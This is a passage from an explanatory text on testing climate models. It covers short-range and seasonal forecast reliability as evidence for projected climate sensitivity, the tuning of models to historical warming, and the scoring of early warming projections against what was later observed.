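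This can happen because winds and other processes adjust to the excess heating within days, and the model settles into a new balance that may have reasonable rainfall. Palmer gives another reason in *Towards the Seamless Prediction of Weather and Climate*. A few large patterns, such as El Niño, dominate variations in climate, so errors in quite different parametrizations can have similar effects on the climate. One parametrization may then mask an error in another by pushing the same pattern the opposite way.

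Errors are much harder to miss in the first six hours of a forecast, because each process is acting on a state close to the real atmosphere and its effects have had little time to spread. To mask excess heating by convection completely, another process would have to cool the air by the same amount at every place and height where convection is too strong. This is very unlikely, because different processes dominate in different regions and at different heights. New observations also keep correcting the model's state, which prevents it from reaching a balance that differs from the real atmosphere's. Errors can still partly cancel, so a low score does not mean that every formula is right.

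Rodwell and Palmer made a separate analysis for each version of the model to keep the comparison fair. About 3 km above the Amazon, the low-entrainment version's analysis had 6.0 g of water vapour per kilogram of air, and the standard version's had 7.2 g. If the researchers had started one version from the other's analysis, the mismatch would have caused part of the drift.

Testing one version of a model with this method takes less than 5% as much computing as a 100-year climate run, so researchers can test many versions. In the first hours of a forecast, the effects of changing different settings roughly add up, so researchers can estimate the score for a combination of changes from separate tests. In one earlier study, 23 settings for fast physics allowed about 15 billion combinations. Rodwell and Palmer estimated that 1,275 tests would be enough to cover them.

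But the result does not show that the real ECS is below 6°C. Rodwell and Palmer used a different model from the one climateprediction.net used, and they stress that they can't use their result to narrow the project's range. Rodwell says that the project's highest ECS could be halved if the same result held for the project's model. The test also covers only fast physics, which includes about 80% of the settings varied in the earlier study but not slow changes in sea ice or the deep ocean.

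A sensitive model can also do well on the test. Rodwell mentions a later test of the UK Met Office's CMIP6 model, whose ECS is about 5.5°C, up from 3.2°C in the previous version and far above the IPCC's likely range. Much of the increase came from new formulas for airborne particles and for clouds that contain both ice and liquid water. In three-month trials, the model scored 0.97 with both new formulas and 1.03 with neither, so the changes that raised its ECS also made the first hours of its forecasts slightly more accurate. This is a reason to keep the new formulas, but the ECS could still be wrong because of errors elsewhere in the model.

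### Calibrating a projection with seasonal forecasts

Someone planning a water supply can't do much with a drift in degrees per day. Doblas-Reyes, Palmer and colleagues (2007), in *Reliability of precipitation*, give the example of southern England, where two dry winters in a row between 2004 and 2006 raised the question of whether the country needed a national water grid. Climate models broadly agreed that wet winters would become more common in northern Europe, but they could have agreed because they shared the same errors.

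Palmer and colleagues proposed using seasonal forecasts to estimate how far to discount the probabilities in climate projections. They measured the reliability of seasonal hindcasts from DEMETER, a European project that combined several models, and used it to adjust the rainfall probabilities in projections from the IPCC's fourth assessment.

The calculation is simplest for an event such as a winter in the wettest third of past winters, which by definition has a past frequency of 1/3. A forecaster plots the hindcasts on a reliability diagram and fits a straight line. Weisheimer and Palmer (2014) point out in *On the reliability of seasonal climate forecasts* that for such events the line always passes through the point where the forecast probability and the observed frequency are 1/3. The slope, $b$, is therefore enough to describe the line, and it is 1 for reliable forecasts.

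To calibrate a forecast, the forecaster replaces the stated probability with the frequency that went with it in the past. Palmer and Weisheimer (2018), in *A Simple Pedagogical Model Linking Initial-Value Reliability with Trustworthiness*, describe this as moving each point horizontally to the diagonal of the reliability diagram. If we read the frequency from the fitted line, a stated probability $p$ becomes

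$$p_{\text{cal}}=\frac{1}{3}+b\left(p-\frac{1}{3}\right)$$

Suppose the climate models give a 60% chance that a winter late this century will be that wet, and the slope for seasonal forecasts of wet winters in the same region is 0.3. The calibrated probability is 0.333 + 0.3 × (0.600 − 0.333), or about 0.41. The planner should then expect about 12 wet winters in 30, compared with 18 under the uncalibrated probability and 10 in the past climate.

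If the slope is zero, the formula gives a calibrated probability of 1/3 whatever the models project, so the planner would be assuming no change even if there were good physical reasons to expect one. A slope of −0.2 would turn the 60% into 28%, so a projected increase in wet winters would become a decrease. Nobody should use the formula mechanically in that case, because a negative slope is a reason to distrust the model but hardly evidence that the opposite will happen.

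The adjustment mattered most where seasonal forecasts were poor. For dry winters in northern Europe, Palmer concluded that users should discount the strong probabilities in the IPCC projections. Doblas-Reyes and colleagues also found a particularly large effect on rainfall projections for Europe. The adjustment depends on the assumption that whatever makes seasonal probabilities overconfident makes projected probabilities overconfident to the same degree. Other climate scientists have disputed this assumption.

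### Where seasonal forecasts are reliable

Weisheimer and Palmer measured these slopes for 21 land regions, using hindcasts from the seasonal system that ECMWF introduced in 2011. The hindcasts covered 1981 to 2010, and each was an ensemble of 51 runs. They looked at predictions of temperature and rainfall for June–August and December–February, made two to four months ahead. To estimate the uncertainty in each slope, they recalculated the slope from 1,000 random resamples of the hindcasts and took the range that held the middle 75% of results.

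They then sorted the results into five categories. In category 5, the range includes a slope of 1 and lies entirely within the region where the forecasts do better than always forecasting the event's past frequency. In category 4, the range excludes 1 but stays at 0.5 or above. Lower categories have weaker relationships between forecasts and outcomes. Weisheimer and Palmer warn that forecasts with a negative slope could lead people to make exceptionally poor decisions, because the event happens less often as its forecast probability rises.

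| Category | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Perfect | Warm December–February in the Sahel |
| 4 | Still very useful | Wet June–August in East Africa |
| 3 | Marginally useful | Dry December–February in West Africa |
| 2 | Not useful | Dry June–August in southern Europe |
| 1 | Dangerously useless | Dry June–August in northern Europe |

Most temperature forecasts over land were at least marginally useful. Rainfall forecasts did worse overall. Their most common category was "marginally useful", though the second most common was "perfect". In northern Europe, forecasts of wet winters were marginally useful, but forecasts of dry winters were not useful. Some of these categories are probably wrong, because a 75% range should miss the true slope about one time in four, and each region has only 30 winters of data.

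Reliability can also disappear within a single forecast. Palmer and Weisheimer examined 32-day hindcasts from ECMWF's monthly system, with 80 start dates between 1989 and 2008. They looked at the forecast probability that a week's rainfall would be in the driest third for that part of Europe. The probabilities were reliable for days 4 to 11. For days 12 to 18 the line on the reliability diagram was flat, and it stayed flat to the end of the month, meaning that dry weeks were about as common after a high probability as after a low one.

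Palmer and Weisheimer think slowly growing model error is the likely cause of the lost reliability, because the loss appeared only after the usual range of weather forecasts. The atmosphere's limited predictability does not explain it alone, since forecasts that always gave about 1/3 would still have been reliable. Small ensemble size may also have contributed. When there is nothing to predict, chance alone makes the probability from a ten-member ensemble vary by about 0.15 around 1/3, which also flattens the line. Either way, the forecasts' reliability in the second week did not carry over to the third.

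### A high-resolution model as stand-in for the future

Nobody can yet check whether calibrated projections for the late 21st century are better than uncalibrated ones, so Matsueda, Weisheimer and Palmer (2016), in *Calibrating climate change time-slice projections with estimates of seasonal forecast reliability*, tested the method on a simulated future. They used one atmospheric model at two resolutions and treated the high-resolution output as the truth.

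They ran both versions for the late 20th century and the late 21st, supplying sea surface temperatures and sea ice from outside the model. For the later period, the sea temperatures came from CMIP projections. They also ran seasonal hindcasts with the low-resolution version for the late 20th century and measured the hindcasts' reliability against the high-resolution run for the same years. They used those results to calibrate the low-resolution version's probabilities for the late 21st century, which brought them closer to the high-resolution version's projections.

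This is a real test of the method because the calibration used only the earlier period and the comparison used the later one. It shows that, in at least one case, errors in seasonal forecasts contained useful information about errors in a projection. But it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from that information. Moving every probability part of the way towards 1/3, without using any seasonal forecasts, would also improve agreement wherever the low-resolution version exaggerates the change.

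The high-resolution version also resembles the low-resolution one much more closely than the real atmosphere does. If both lack a process or share a faulty cloud formula, they can agree and still be wrong about 2100. Because both versions used the same sea temperatures and sea ice, the experiment tests only fast atmospheric processes such as clouds and convection. It can't reveal errors in how much heat the ocean absorbs or how quickly sea ice melts, and a projection for 2100 depends on both.

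## What short-range reliability says about long-term response

In 2009, Scaife and five co-authors published a comment disputing that unreliable seasonal forecasts are a reason to discount a model's climate projections. As Palmer and Weisheimer summarise it, forecasts up to a season ahead only estimate the coming internal variability, so they are largely irrelevant to whether a model has the right forced response.

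The objection has some force. A forecast for next winter depends mostly on the present state of the ocean, such as whether an El Niño is developing, and carbon dioxide barely changes in that time. A model might therefore forecast seasons well without responding properly to carbon dioxide. Cai, Shin and colleagues (2009) examined a similar case, using seasonal hindcasts for 1982 to 2006 from an American forecasting model that held greenhouse gases at their 1988 level. The hindcasts followed the year-to-year changes in temperature very closely. They also had a noticeable error that changed over the 25 years, but it took decades of forecasts to reveal it.

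The main source of uncertainty in a prediction also depends on how far ahead the prediction is. RealClimate (2009), a blog by climate scientists, describes an estimate by Hawkins and Sutton in which internal variability dominates the uncertainty over short periods, especially for small areas. Uncertainty about the models and the scenario grows with time. If that estimate is right, seasonal forecasts mostly test how well a model handles internal variability, which matters much less by 2100.

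### A ball, two channels and a fan

Palmer and Weisheimer answer with a toy system whose forced response is completely wrong, and in which ordinary forecasts reveal the problem in advance.

In a toy example, a ball dropped onto a ridge rolls off to one side, runs down a channel and lands in one of two cups. The left cup stands for normal westerly flow, and the right cup for blocking, in which a long-lasting area of high pressure obstructs the usual westerly winds. In the toy "model" the channels run straight, so a ball that falls to the left of the ridge lands in the left cup, but in the toy "reality" the channels cross, so the same ball lands in the right cup.

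A fan represents greenhouse gases. With the fan off, the ball lands in each cup half the time, in both the model and reality. With the fan on, more balls fall to the left of the ridge. The model then predicts less blocking, but in reality blocking becomes more common.

Comparing the model's climate with the real one would not reveal the problem, because the model's cups are in the right places and each catches half the balls. Palmer and Weisheimer accept that a very detailed statistical analysis could in principle detect the missing crossing. But the crossing accounts for so little of the overall variation that researchers could easily overlook it.

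Now suppose a forecaster uses the model while the fan is still off. She observes where the ball is, starts the model from the same position, and gives a probability that the ball will land in the left cup. Palmer and Weisheimer consider six kinds of starting position.

| Start | Position of the ball | Forecast probability of left cup | Observed frequency of left cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left side, below the crossing | 100% | 100% |
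| B | Right side, below the crossing | 0% | 0% |
| C | On the ridge | 50% | 50% |
| D | At the crossing | 100% | 50% |
| E | Right side, above the crossing | 0% | 100% |
| F | Left side, above the crossing | 100% | 0% |

If the six starts are equally common, the ball lands in the left cup half the time whether the forecast was 100% (A, D and F), 0% (B and E) or 50%, so the line on the reliability diagram is flat. This gives the forecaster good reason to distrust the model before anyone switches on the fan. The missing crossing causes both the bad forecasts and the wrong response.

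Start C is also relevant to a dispute about attribution, which means estimating how much more likely greenhouse gases made a particular heatwave or flood. Stott and colleagues (2016) largely discounted reliability diagrams for this purpose, because scientists can attribute an event correctly even if nobody could have predicted it. Palmer and Weisheimer reply that the diagrams also test unpredictable cases. At C, for example, the right forecast is 50%, so a model that gave 90% would fail. They also cite Bellprat and Doblas-Reyes (2016), who found with a simple statistical climate model that larger model errors can both reduce reliability and exaggerate the share of an event's risk due to climate change.

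The ball and fan show that forecasts can be relevant to the forced response. They don't show how often this happens with real climate models, because Palmer and Weisheimer designed the system so that one missing feature would spoil both the forecasts and the response. If the model instead had the right channels but a fan that blew the wrong way, every forecast with the fan off would be reliable, and the response to the fan would still be wrong. Palmer and Weisheimer call reliability a "necessary (but certainly not sufficient)" condition for confidence in a model's response.

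They chose blocking because climate models may have this kind of problem. Most models project less blocking over northern Europe as greenhouse gases increase, but no clear theory explains why. The models also produce too little blocking in the present climate, even with 25 km grid cells. In climate models, the missing crossing might correspond to an occasional error in how large atmospheric waves respond to heating in the tropics, or to a poor representation of the stratosphere. Combining several models might not help, because they share the shortage of long-lived blocking.

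### From error growth to forced response

Christensen and Berner (2019), in *From reliable weather forecasts to skilful climate response*, looked for a more general link between forecasts and the forced response. They start with the way small errors develop. If two runs of a model differ at first by a small amount $\epsilon(0)$, their difference after a time $\tau$ is

$$\epsilon(\tau)=M(\tau)\,\epsilon(0)$$

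The error-growth operator $M(\tau)$ is a table of numbers that shows how a small change in any variable now affects every variable after a time $\tau$.

Reliability tests $M$ indirectly. In a reliable ensemble, the real atmosphere behaves like one more member, so it should drift away from the other members about as fast as they drift away from each other. The model's $M$ determines how fast the members separate, while the real atmosphere's drift from them depends on its own $M$ and on errors in the model's equations. If those errors are small, reliable forecasts suggest that the model's $M$ is close to the real one.

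The same operator determines the forced response. A constant forcing acts like a small push, $g$, that the system receives again at every moment. By now, a push from a time $\tau$ ago has turned into a change of $M(\tau)g$. Adding up the effects of all past pushes gives the change in the average climate:

$$\delta\langle x\rangle=\int_0^\infty M(\tau)\,g\,d\tau$$

Here $M$ is an average over all the states the unforced climate passes through. A small error can grow in a chaotic system, but its effects vary with the starting state, so the average effect eventually fades.

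This answers the strongest form of the objection. Forecasts do test internal variability, but that variability and the system's response to forcing both depend on $M$. However, the integral covers all lags, while a forecast tests $M$ only at lags up to the forecast's length.

Christensen and Berner tested the equation on a system of three equations that Lorenz devised in 1963 as a simplified model of convection. To estimate $M$, they ran the system for 100 million time units. Every two units they started three extra runs, each with one variable shifted by 0.01, and followed them for ten units. The equation predicted the variables X and Y well, even under a forcing comparable to their normal variations. It predicted no change in the third variable, Z, which was right for small forcings but not for the largest.

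The forcing pushed X downwards, but the average of X went up because the effects at later lags outweighed the direct effect at lag zero. A researcher who knew $M$ only at the shortest lags would have wrongly predicted a decrease.

The number of runs needed to calculate $M$ directly becomes impractically large at long lags, even for Lorenz's three equations, so researchers have to use approximations for climate models.

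### Why slow modes matter most

Christensen and Berner use "mode" for a pattern of variation with its own timescale, such as El Niño. In the simplest case, a disturbance to a mode dies away exponentially, so that $M(\tau)=e^{-\tau/T}$, where $T$ is the mode's timescale. The mode's total response to a steady push $g$ is then $gT$, and a forecast of length $L$ covers this fraction of it:

$$1-e^{-L/T}$$

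A 90-day forecast covers 99.99% of the response of a mode with a 10-day timescale, but about 0.8% of the response of a mode with a 30-year timescale.

| Length of forecast | 10-day mode | 1-year mode | 30-year mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 63% | 2.7% | 0.09% |
| 90 days | 99.99% | 22% | 0.8% |
| 10 years | 100% | 99.995% | 28% |

The slow mode also responds more strongly, because the total response is $gT$. The same push has about 1,100 times as much effect on the 30-year mode as on the 10-day mode. If both modes receive equal pushes, a 90-day forecast covers only 0.9% of their combined response. Christensen and Berner make the same point for systems with many modes. The fastest-changing modes dominate the spread of a short forecast but usually contribute little to the forced response. The exception is a forcing that pushes only one mode, since the model then needs to get only that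 mode right.

Longer forecasts are not a practical solution for the slowest modes. A forecast has to run for 90 years to cover 95% of the response of a 30-year mode, and by then people could check the projection against observations.

Suppose two climate models have the same forcing and absorb heat like a layer of water about 300 m deep, but differ in λ, the extra heat the planet loses to space per degree of warming. λ is 1.3 W/m² per degree in model A and 0.8 in model B. Doubled carbon dioxide will eventually warm model A by 3°C and model B by 4.9°C. If both models instead start 1°C too warm with no forcing, then after 90 days model A is still 0.992°C too warm and model B is 0.995°C too warm. This 0.003°C difference is far smaller than the usual year-to-year fluctuations in global temperature, so seasonal forecasts would be almost useless for choosing between the models.

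Tests of fast processes can still be informative, because clouds form and disappear within hours but still affect λ. Christensen and Berner therefore distinguish processes, such as cloud formation, from modes. A fault in the formula for a fast process can affect both fast and slow modes. They think this is the main reason for the apparent connection between climate sensitivity and Rodwell and Palmer's very short forecasts. Such forecasts can reveal a faulty formula, but their scores do not measure how much the fault changes the eventual warming.

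Some direct evidence suggests that changes to fast processes affect slower modes. Many weather centres now add random variations to their parametrizations, which makes weather forecasts much more reliable. Christensen and Berner report that the same kind of change greatly altered El Niño in climate models. In one model, it improved the timescales of the slowest patterns in the tropical Pacific.

In real forecasts, too, reliability at one timescale can be a poor guide to reliability at another. In *On the Reliability of Seasonal Forecasts*, Palmer and Weisheimer (2012) rated ECMWF's seasonal system on an earlier version of their scale, from 1 (worst) to 5. For central North America, forecasts made on 1 May scored 5 for a wet May but 1 for a wet June–August. For dry weather in southern Europe, the score fell from 4 for May to 2 for the summer. However, forecasts of warm December–February sea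 temperatures in the central tropical Pacific were almost perfectly reliable. El Niño develops over months, so these forecasts do test a slower mode, but it is still far faster than the warming of the deep ocean.

### Three forecast models for an artificial climate

To test whether reliability would identify the right response, Christensen and Berner needed a climate they could force and observe for as long as they liked. They used a system that Lorenz proposed in 1996, with eight large, slow variables arranged in a ring, each connected to 32 small, fast ones. One time unit corresponds to about five days of real weather.

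Christensen and Berner treated the full system as the truth and built three simpler models of it, which predict only the slow variables:

- The linear model is purely statistical. It treats changes in the slow variables as proportional to their current values, plus random noise, and takes its numbers from the past behaviour of the true system.
- The white-noise model keeps the true equations for the slow variables, but replaces the fast variables with a formula and a random multiplier. It draws a new, independent multiplier at each step.
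- The red-noise model is the same, except that each multiplier resembles the previous one. This imitates the fast variables more closely, because their effects persist for a while.

They fitted all three models to the unforced system and did not retune them. They then applied two forcings to the true system and to each model. The symmetric forcing added 3 to the existing forcing of 20 on all eight slow variables, and the asymmetric forcing added 3 on only one. Each run lasted 10,000 time units, equivalent to about 137 years.

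Christensen and Berner also made forecasts of the unforced system from 300 start dates, with 40 ensemble members each. Every member started from the exact true state, so the members differed only in their random noise. The forecasts gave the probability that a slow variable would be above its long-term average. They checked reliability at a lead time of 0.15 time units (about 18 hours), the timescale of the mode that the symmetric forcing pushes, and at 2.8 units (about 14 days), just before the forecasts from the two noise models lost their remaining skill. The asymmetric forcing does not match any single mode, so they expected the response to it to depend mainly on the slowest modes.

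| Model | Forecasts at 0.15 units | Forecasts at 2.8 units | Symmetric response | Asymmetric response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Reliable | Reliable | Too strong | Wrong |
| White noise | Unreliable | Unreliable | Too weak | About right |
| Red noise | Reliable | Reliable | Right | Right |

The red-noise model behaved as advocates of seamless prediction would hope. The linear model was also reliable at both lead times, but its response was poor. Its small disturbances grew too fast, so the ensemble spread out quickly, and its equations were badly wrong, so its forecasts had large errors. Reliability requires only that the spread match the errors, and it did. By 2.8 units, the linear model rarely gave a probability far from the long-term frequency, so its forecasts were reliable but of little use.

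Comparing the models' skill as well as their reliability could have revealed the problem. The two noise models remained skilful for much longer than the linear model, so the linear model's errors were not just due to chaos. This suggests comparing real models in the same way. If a rival can forecast with much smaller errors from the same observations, the less accurate model's reliability is weak evidence that it responds correctly to forcing.

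The white-noise model had the opposite problem. Its ensembles spread out too little, so its forecasts were overconfident at both lead times, but it still got the response to the asymmetric forcing about right. Christensen and Berner (2018), in *From reliable initialised forecasts to skilful climate projection*, call this a "lesson in caution". They attribute it to the model misrepresenting the fast modes but capturing the slow ones. The model's forecasts could not have shown this, because errors in fast modes also spoil forecasts at longer lead times. A separate reason to believe the explanation is that the model used the true equations for the slow variables, an advantage climate modellers do not have for ice sheets or vegetation.

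Three models of one artificial system can show that exceptions exist, but not how common they are among climate models. The system also has a much narrower range of timescales than the Earth. Its slowest modes last for the equivalent of a few weeks, so forecasts can cover nearly all of them.

### Whether reliability is necessary

The linear model confirms Palmer and Weisheimer's view that short-range reliability is not sufficient for a correct long-term response. The white-noise model is harder to reconcile with their claim that reliability is necessary, because it shows that a model can respond correctly to at least one forcing while making unreliable forecasts.

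Their claim, though, was about what people need in order to have confidence in a model. Someone who had seen only the white-noise model's forecasts would have had no good reason to trust its response, even though the response was about right, unless they also knew that the model used the correct equations for the slow variables. Unreliable forecasts remove one reason to trust a projection, but they don't show that it is wrong, and other evidence may still support it.

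If Christensen and Berner had used seasonal forecasts to calibrate the overconfident white-noise model's projections, they would have weakened its asymmetric response, which was about right, and its symmetric response, which was already too weak.

Forecasts at several lead times can help find the cause of unreliability. If a model is already unreliable in the first few days, errors in its fast modes may also cause the later problems, and its slow modes could be fine. If its forecasts start out reliable and become unreliable later, slower modes are a more likely cause. ECMWF's monthly forecasts of dry weeks in Europe followed the second pattern, becoming unreliable after day 11. This is somewhat stronger evidence of errors in the slower modes than the white-noise model's failures were, although "slower" here means weeks.

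### When the inference holds

Christensen and Berner's argument supports going from reliable forecasts to a correct forced response if:

1. The forecasts are long enough to test the modes that dominate the response.
2. Model error is small, so that the forecasts are reliable because disturbances grow at the right rate.
3. The model includes every part of the climate system that matters for the response.
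4. The forcing is small enough for the response to be roughly proportional to it.
5. The projection is about average conditions.

For global warming by 2100, seasonal forecasts clearly fail the first condition, because they are too short to test how the deep ocean takes up heat. They often fail the third as well, because when the forecasting model contains only an atmosphere and an ocean, its record doesn't test how ice sheets or vegetation will respond.

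On the fourth condition, Christensen and Berner point out that the forcing from human emissions far exceeds the natural variation in records of past climates, but they cite Lucarini and colleagues (2017), who found that the linear theory is still useful for predicting climate change. The fifth condition rules out many of the questions that planners ask, such as how much more often droughts and floods will happen. Christensen and Berner offer no evidence that reliable forecasts indicate the right change in extremes.

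The theory also assumes that the unforced climate has stable statistics, but the real climate is already changing. Long sets of hindcasts offer a partial check. Palmer and Weisheimer describe a proposal to use 110 years of seasonal hindcasts to compare reliability in the early 20th century with that in recent decades, after substantial warming. If a model stayed reliable throughout, that would be some evidence that its reliability can survive a change in climate, though many projections cover more warming than has occurred so far.

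A regional projection depends on how much and where the oceans will warm, and on how winds and rain will respond to that warming. Seasonal forecasts reveal little about the ocean warming, which depends on slow modes. The response of winds and rain depends largely on atmospheric processes that adjust within days or weeks, and every El Niño tests it by warming part of the ocean. If a model repeatedly mispredicts how rainfall in a region responds to El Niño, planners have good reason to distrust its rainfall projections there. A good record is a weaker reason to trust them, because the oceans will not warm in the same pattern as in an El Niño, and the added carbon dioxide also affects rainfall directly.

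## Testing on the past century and on old projections

Seasonal forecasts end too soon to test how the deep ocean takes up heat. The period since 1850 is long enough to test at least part of that process, and modelling centres simulate this period for CMIP. They start a model in pre-industrial conditions and supply estimates of the forcing from greenhouse gases, volcanoes, the sun and aerosols (tiny airborne particles, many of them pollution). They then compare the simulated warming with observations. The runs do not start from observed weather, so nobody expects their El Niños to occur in the right years.

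Energy conservation shows how much a match can prove. The heat going into the planet is N = F − λΔT, and while the forcing rises gradually, N is roughly proportional to the warming, so N ≈ κΔT, where κ measures how readily the deep ocean takes up heat. Combining the two gives

$$\Delta T \approx \frac{F}{\lambda+\kappa}$$

*The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) reports that λ ranges from 0.6 to 1.8 W/m² per degree in climate models, and κ from about 0.5 to 1.2. Their sum averages about 2, and the models' forcing, F, had reached about 1.7 W/m² in 2003, so a typical model should have warmed by about 0.85°C by then. Matching the observed warming again leaves the model underdetermined, because errors in F, λ and κ can offset each other.

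### Tuning with the answer in view

Modellers also know how much the planet has warmed before they finish their models. When Hourdin and colleagues surveyed 23 modelling centres in 2014, 35% rated 20th-century warming as a very important or decisive target, while 30% would not consider it at all during development. The most common decisive target was the balance between the sunlight the planet absorbs and the heat it loses to space. An error of 1 W/m² in that balance typically changes a model's temperature by 0.5 to 1.5°C. Clouds cool the planet by about 20 W/m², but this figure is uncertain by several W/m², so modellers mostly adjust the clouds, which can also change λ.

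*Practice and philosophy of climate model tuning* (2017) reports that six American centres did not tune their models to the historical record. Hourdin and colleagues doubt that even a model's developers can be sure of this, because people make many small choices as a model evolves over the years. Someone may stop adjusting a sensitive setting once the simulated warming looks right, or leave out a process that would spoil the match.

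A model can even match past warming better when its physics is less realistic. GFDL CM3, an American climate model, simulated too little warming over the 20th century because its aerosols had a strong cooling effect through clouds. Researchers could make the warming more realistic by letting cloud droplets turn into rain at a smaller size, but that size was smaller than observations supported.

*Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model* (Mauritsen and Roeckner, 2020) describes how the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Germany openly tuned its model to match past warming. When staff corrected programming errors in the model, its ECS rose from 3.5°C to about 7°C. Even before the corrections, the model had simulated more warming than was observed, so they set out to bring ECS down to about 3°C.

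Measuring ECS the usual way would have taken weeks or months for each version, so the developers ran only the atmosphere, once with observed sea temperatures and once with the sea 4°C warmer everywhere, and estimated λ from the extra heat lost to space. Ten simulated years were enough, and both runs finished overnight. The most effective change was to make shallow clouds mix more with the air around them. Weak mixing had also been associated with high sensitivity in the climateprediction.net models. The final version had an ECS of about 2.8°C, and the average of 100 historical runs followed the observed warming closely. This match is weak evidence of the model's quality, because the developers would have kept adjusting the model if the match had been poor.

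### Aerosols that hide a high sensitivity

Aerosols make compensation easy because their cooling effect is so uncertain. According to Hourdin and colleagues, Kiehl (2007) found that, in an earlier group of models, those with higher sensitivity tended to have a smaller total forcing. Their simulations of past warming therefore differed less than their sensitivities would suggest. Some centres may have tuned their models to past warming, deliberately or not, but the pattern has other possible explanations and was less clear in the later CMIP5 models.

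A model whose strong aerosol cooling offsets a high sensitivity to carbon dioxide can match past warming, but it will exaggerate future warming, because clean-air rules are likely to limit aerosols while carbon dioxide builds up.

Mauritsen and Roeckner tested whether stronger aerosol cooling could have made their 7°C version match the observed warming. They used a much simpler model, with an upper and a deep layer, that imitates the full model's global temperature. With an ECS of 7°C and unchanged aerosols, it warmed by about 0.5°C too much. Strengthening the peak aerosol forcing from −0.65 to about −1.5 W/m² removed the excess but made the simulation too cold from the 1960s to the early 2000s. Aerosol cooling grew until the 1970s and then changed little, while greenhouse forcing kept rising, so the two could not cancel in every decade. Several CMIP6 models with high ECS are too cold in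 the same period.

A planner should therefore ask for the whole temperature curve, since it can show errors that don't appear in the total warming. But a model with a high ECS can still follow the observed temperatures quite well if its oceans warm in a pattern that temporarily lets more heat escape to space.

### Whether tuning data can also confirm

The philosophers Katie Steele and Charlotte Werndl argued in 2013 that data used to tune a model can also count in its favour, which many scientists would deny. On their Bayesian account, evidence supports one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first, whether or not modellers also used it to choose the model's settings.

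Suppose two model designs each have one uncertain setting with ten equally plausible values. In design A, six of the ten values give about 1°C of past warming, and in design B only one does. After tuning, both designs match the observed 1°C, so a graph of the tuned models gives no reason to prefer either. But before tuning, the observed warming had a probability of 0.6 under design A and 0.1 under design B. If the two designs seemed equally likely beforehand, the observation raises the probability of A to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. It also eliminates four of A's ten values.

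Steele and Werndl are right that double use is not a fallacy in itself, but in climate science nobody knows the probabilities to use. Centres rarely report how many versions failed before one fitted, and CMIP5 did not require them to document their tuning. If a centre can also choose its aerosol forcing from a wide range, almost any design can be made to fit. The probability of a match then approaches 1 for both designs, and the match hardly favours either. Even in the example, the evidence favours A over B but does not help to choose among A's six remaining settings, which might give very different warming by 2100.

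Hourdin and colleagues describe modellers as divided over whether to keep the temperature record for testing or use it as a valuable constraint. Either choice is defensible, but internal variability alone changes a century's warming by about 0.1°C from one run to another, so tuning a model to match the record more closely than that is a mistake because it fits the model to noise.

### Projections published before the outcome

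Nobody in 1970 could have tuned a model to the warming of the next 30 years, so Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, looked for old papers that projected both global temperature and carbon dioxide. They found 14 projections in 11 papers published between 1970 and 1993, and added the main projections from the first three IPCC reports. They compared what each of the 17 projected for the years after its publication with what happened, up to 2017 or the end of the projection.

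They called a projection consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the projected and observed trends included zero. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent. Four of the others projected too much warming and three too little.

This comparison mixes errors in the model with errors in the assumed forcing. A perfect model would give the wrong temperature if its users expected too much carbon dioxide. In eight of the 17 projections, the forcing grew significantly faster or slower than later estimates of the real forcing. To separate the two kinds of error, Hausfather and colleagues calculated an implied TCR:

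$$\text{TCR}_{\text{implied}} = F_{2\times}\,\frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F_{\text{anthro}}}$$

Here ΔT is the warming, ΔF_anthro is the change in forcing from human activity, and F₂ₓ is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, which they set at 3.7 W/m². They got the ratio by fitting a line to temperature against forcing. They left out volcanic and solar forcing because temperature takes time to respond to a sudden forcing such as an eruption.

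Suppose a model projected 0.18°C of warming per decade and the planet warmed at that rate, but forcing rose by 0.30 W/m² per decade in the model and by 0.40 in reality. The model's implied TCR is 3.7 × 0.18/0.30, or 2.2°C, and the observed value is 3.7 × 0.18/0.40, or 1.7°C. The model was too sensitive and its forcing was too low, and the two errors cancelled. With the correct forcing, it would have projected 0.24°C per decade, a third more than the actual warming.

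By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. The table gives scores for some of them, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change.

| Projection | Score for warming over time | Score for implied TCR |
|---|---|---|
| Manabe, 1970 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Sawyer, 1972 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
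| Broecker, 1975 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario A | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario C | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

Several projections from the 1970s were accurate partly because errors cancelled, as in the example. Manabe, Mitchell, Benson and Broecker all assumed that the atmosphere adjusts to forcing at once, which left out the ocean's delay and made their models warm too much for each unit of forcing. They also left out every forcing except carbon dioxide, so their total forcing was somewhat low. Mitchell's projection has one of the best scores for warming over time but one of the worst for implied TCR.

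Nic Lewis, an independent climate researcher, made a similar point in a comment on these results. Since 1970, total forcing has grown more than 50% faster than forcing from carbon dioxide alone. If an early model included only carbon dioxide and matched observations of both carbon dioxide and warming, its TCR must have been more than 50% too high. Mitchell's was the only 1970s projection with roughly correct carbon dioxide growth, and the only one that failed the implied-TCR test by being too sensitive. Other projections overestimated carbon dioxide, which partly made up for the gases they left out.

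Gavin Schmidt co-wrote the study, and in his blog post about it, *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019), he calls even Sawyer's success "somewhat fortuitous". He says Rasool and Schneider failed because their calculation was missing some physics. Schneider published a much more accurate version with Thompson in 1981.

### How much 14 out of 17 is worth

Removing the forcing errors improved the scores of most later projections but lowered those of several from the 1970s, and the average score over all 17 stayed at 0.69. A projection can be rated "consistent" even when its score is very uncertain. Manabe's was rated consistent on implied TCR, but the 95% range for its score is −0.11 to 0.94, so the projection may have been nearly perfect or no better than predicting no change.

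The 17 projections are also far from independent, so 14 successes are much weaker evidence than they would be in 17 independent trials. The projections all describe the same planet over overlapping periods, and Hansen's three scenarios come from one model. Manabe and Mitchell both used a climate sensitivity of 2.3°C, and Benson, Sawyer and Broecker all used 2.4°C.

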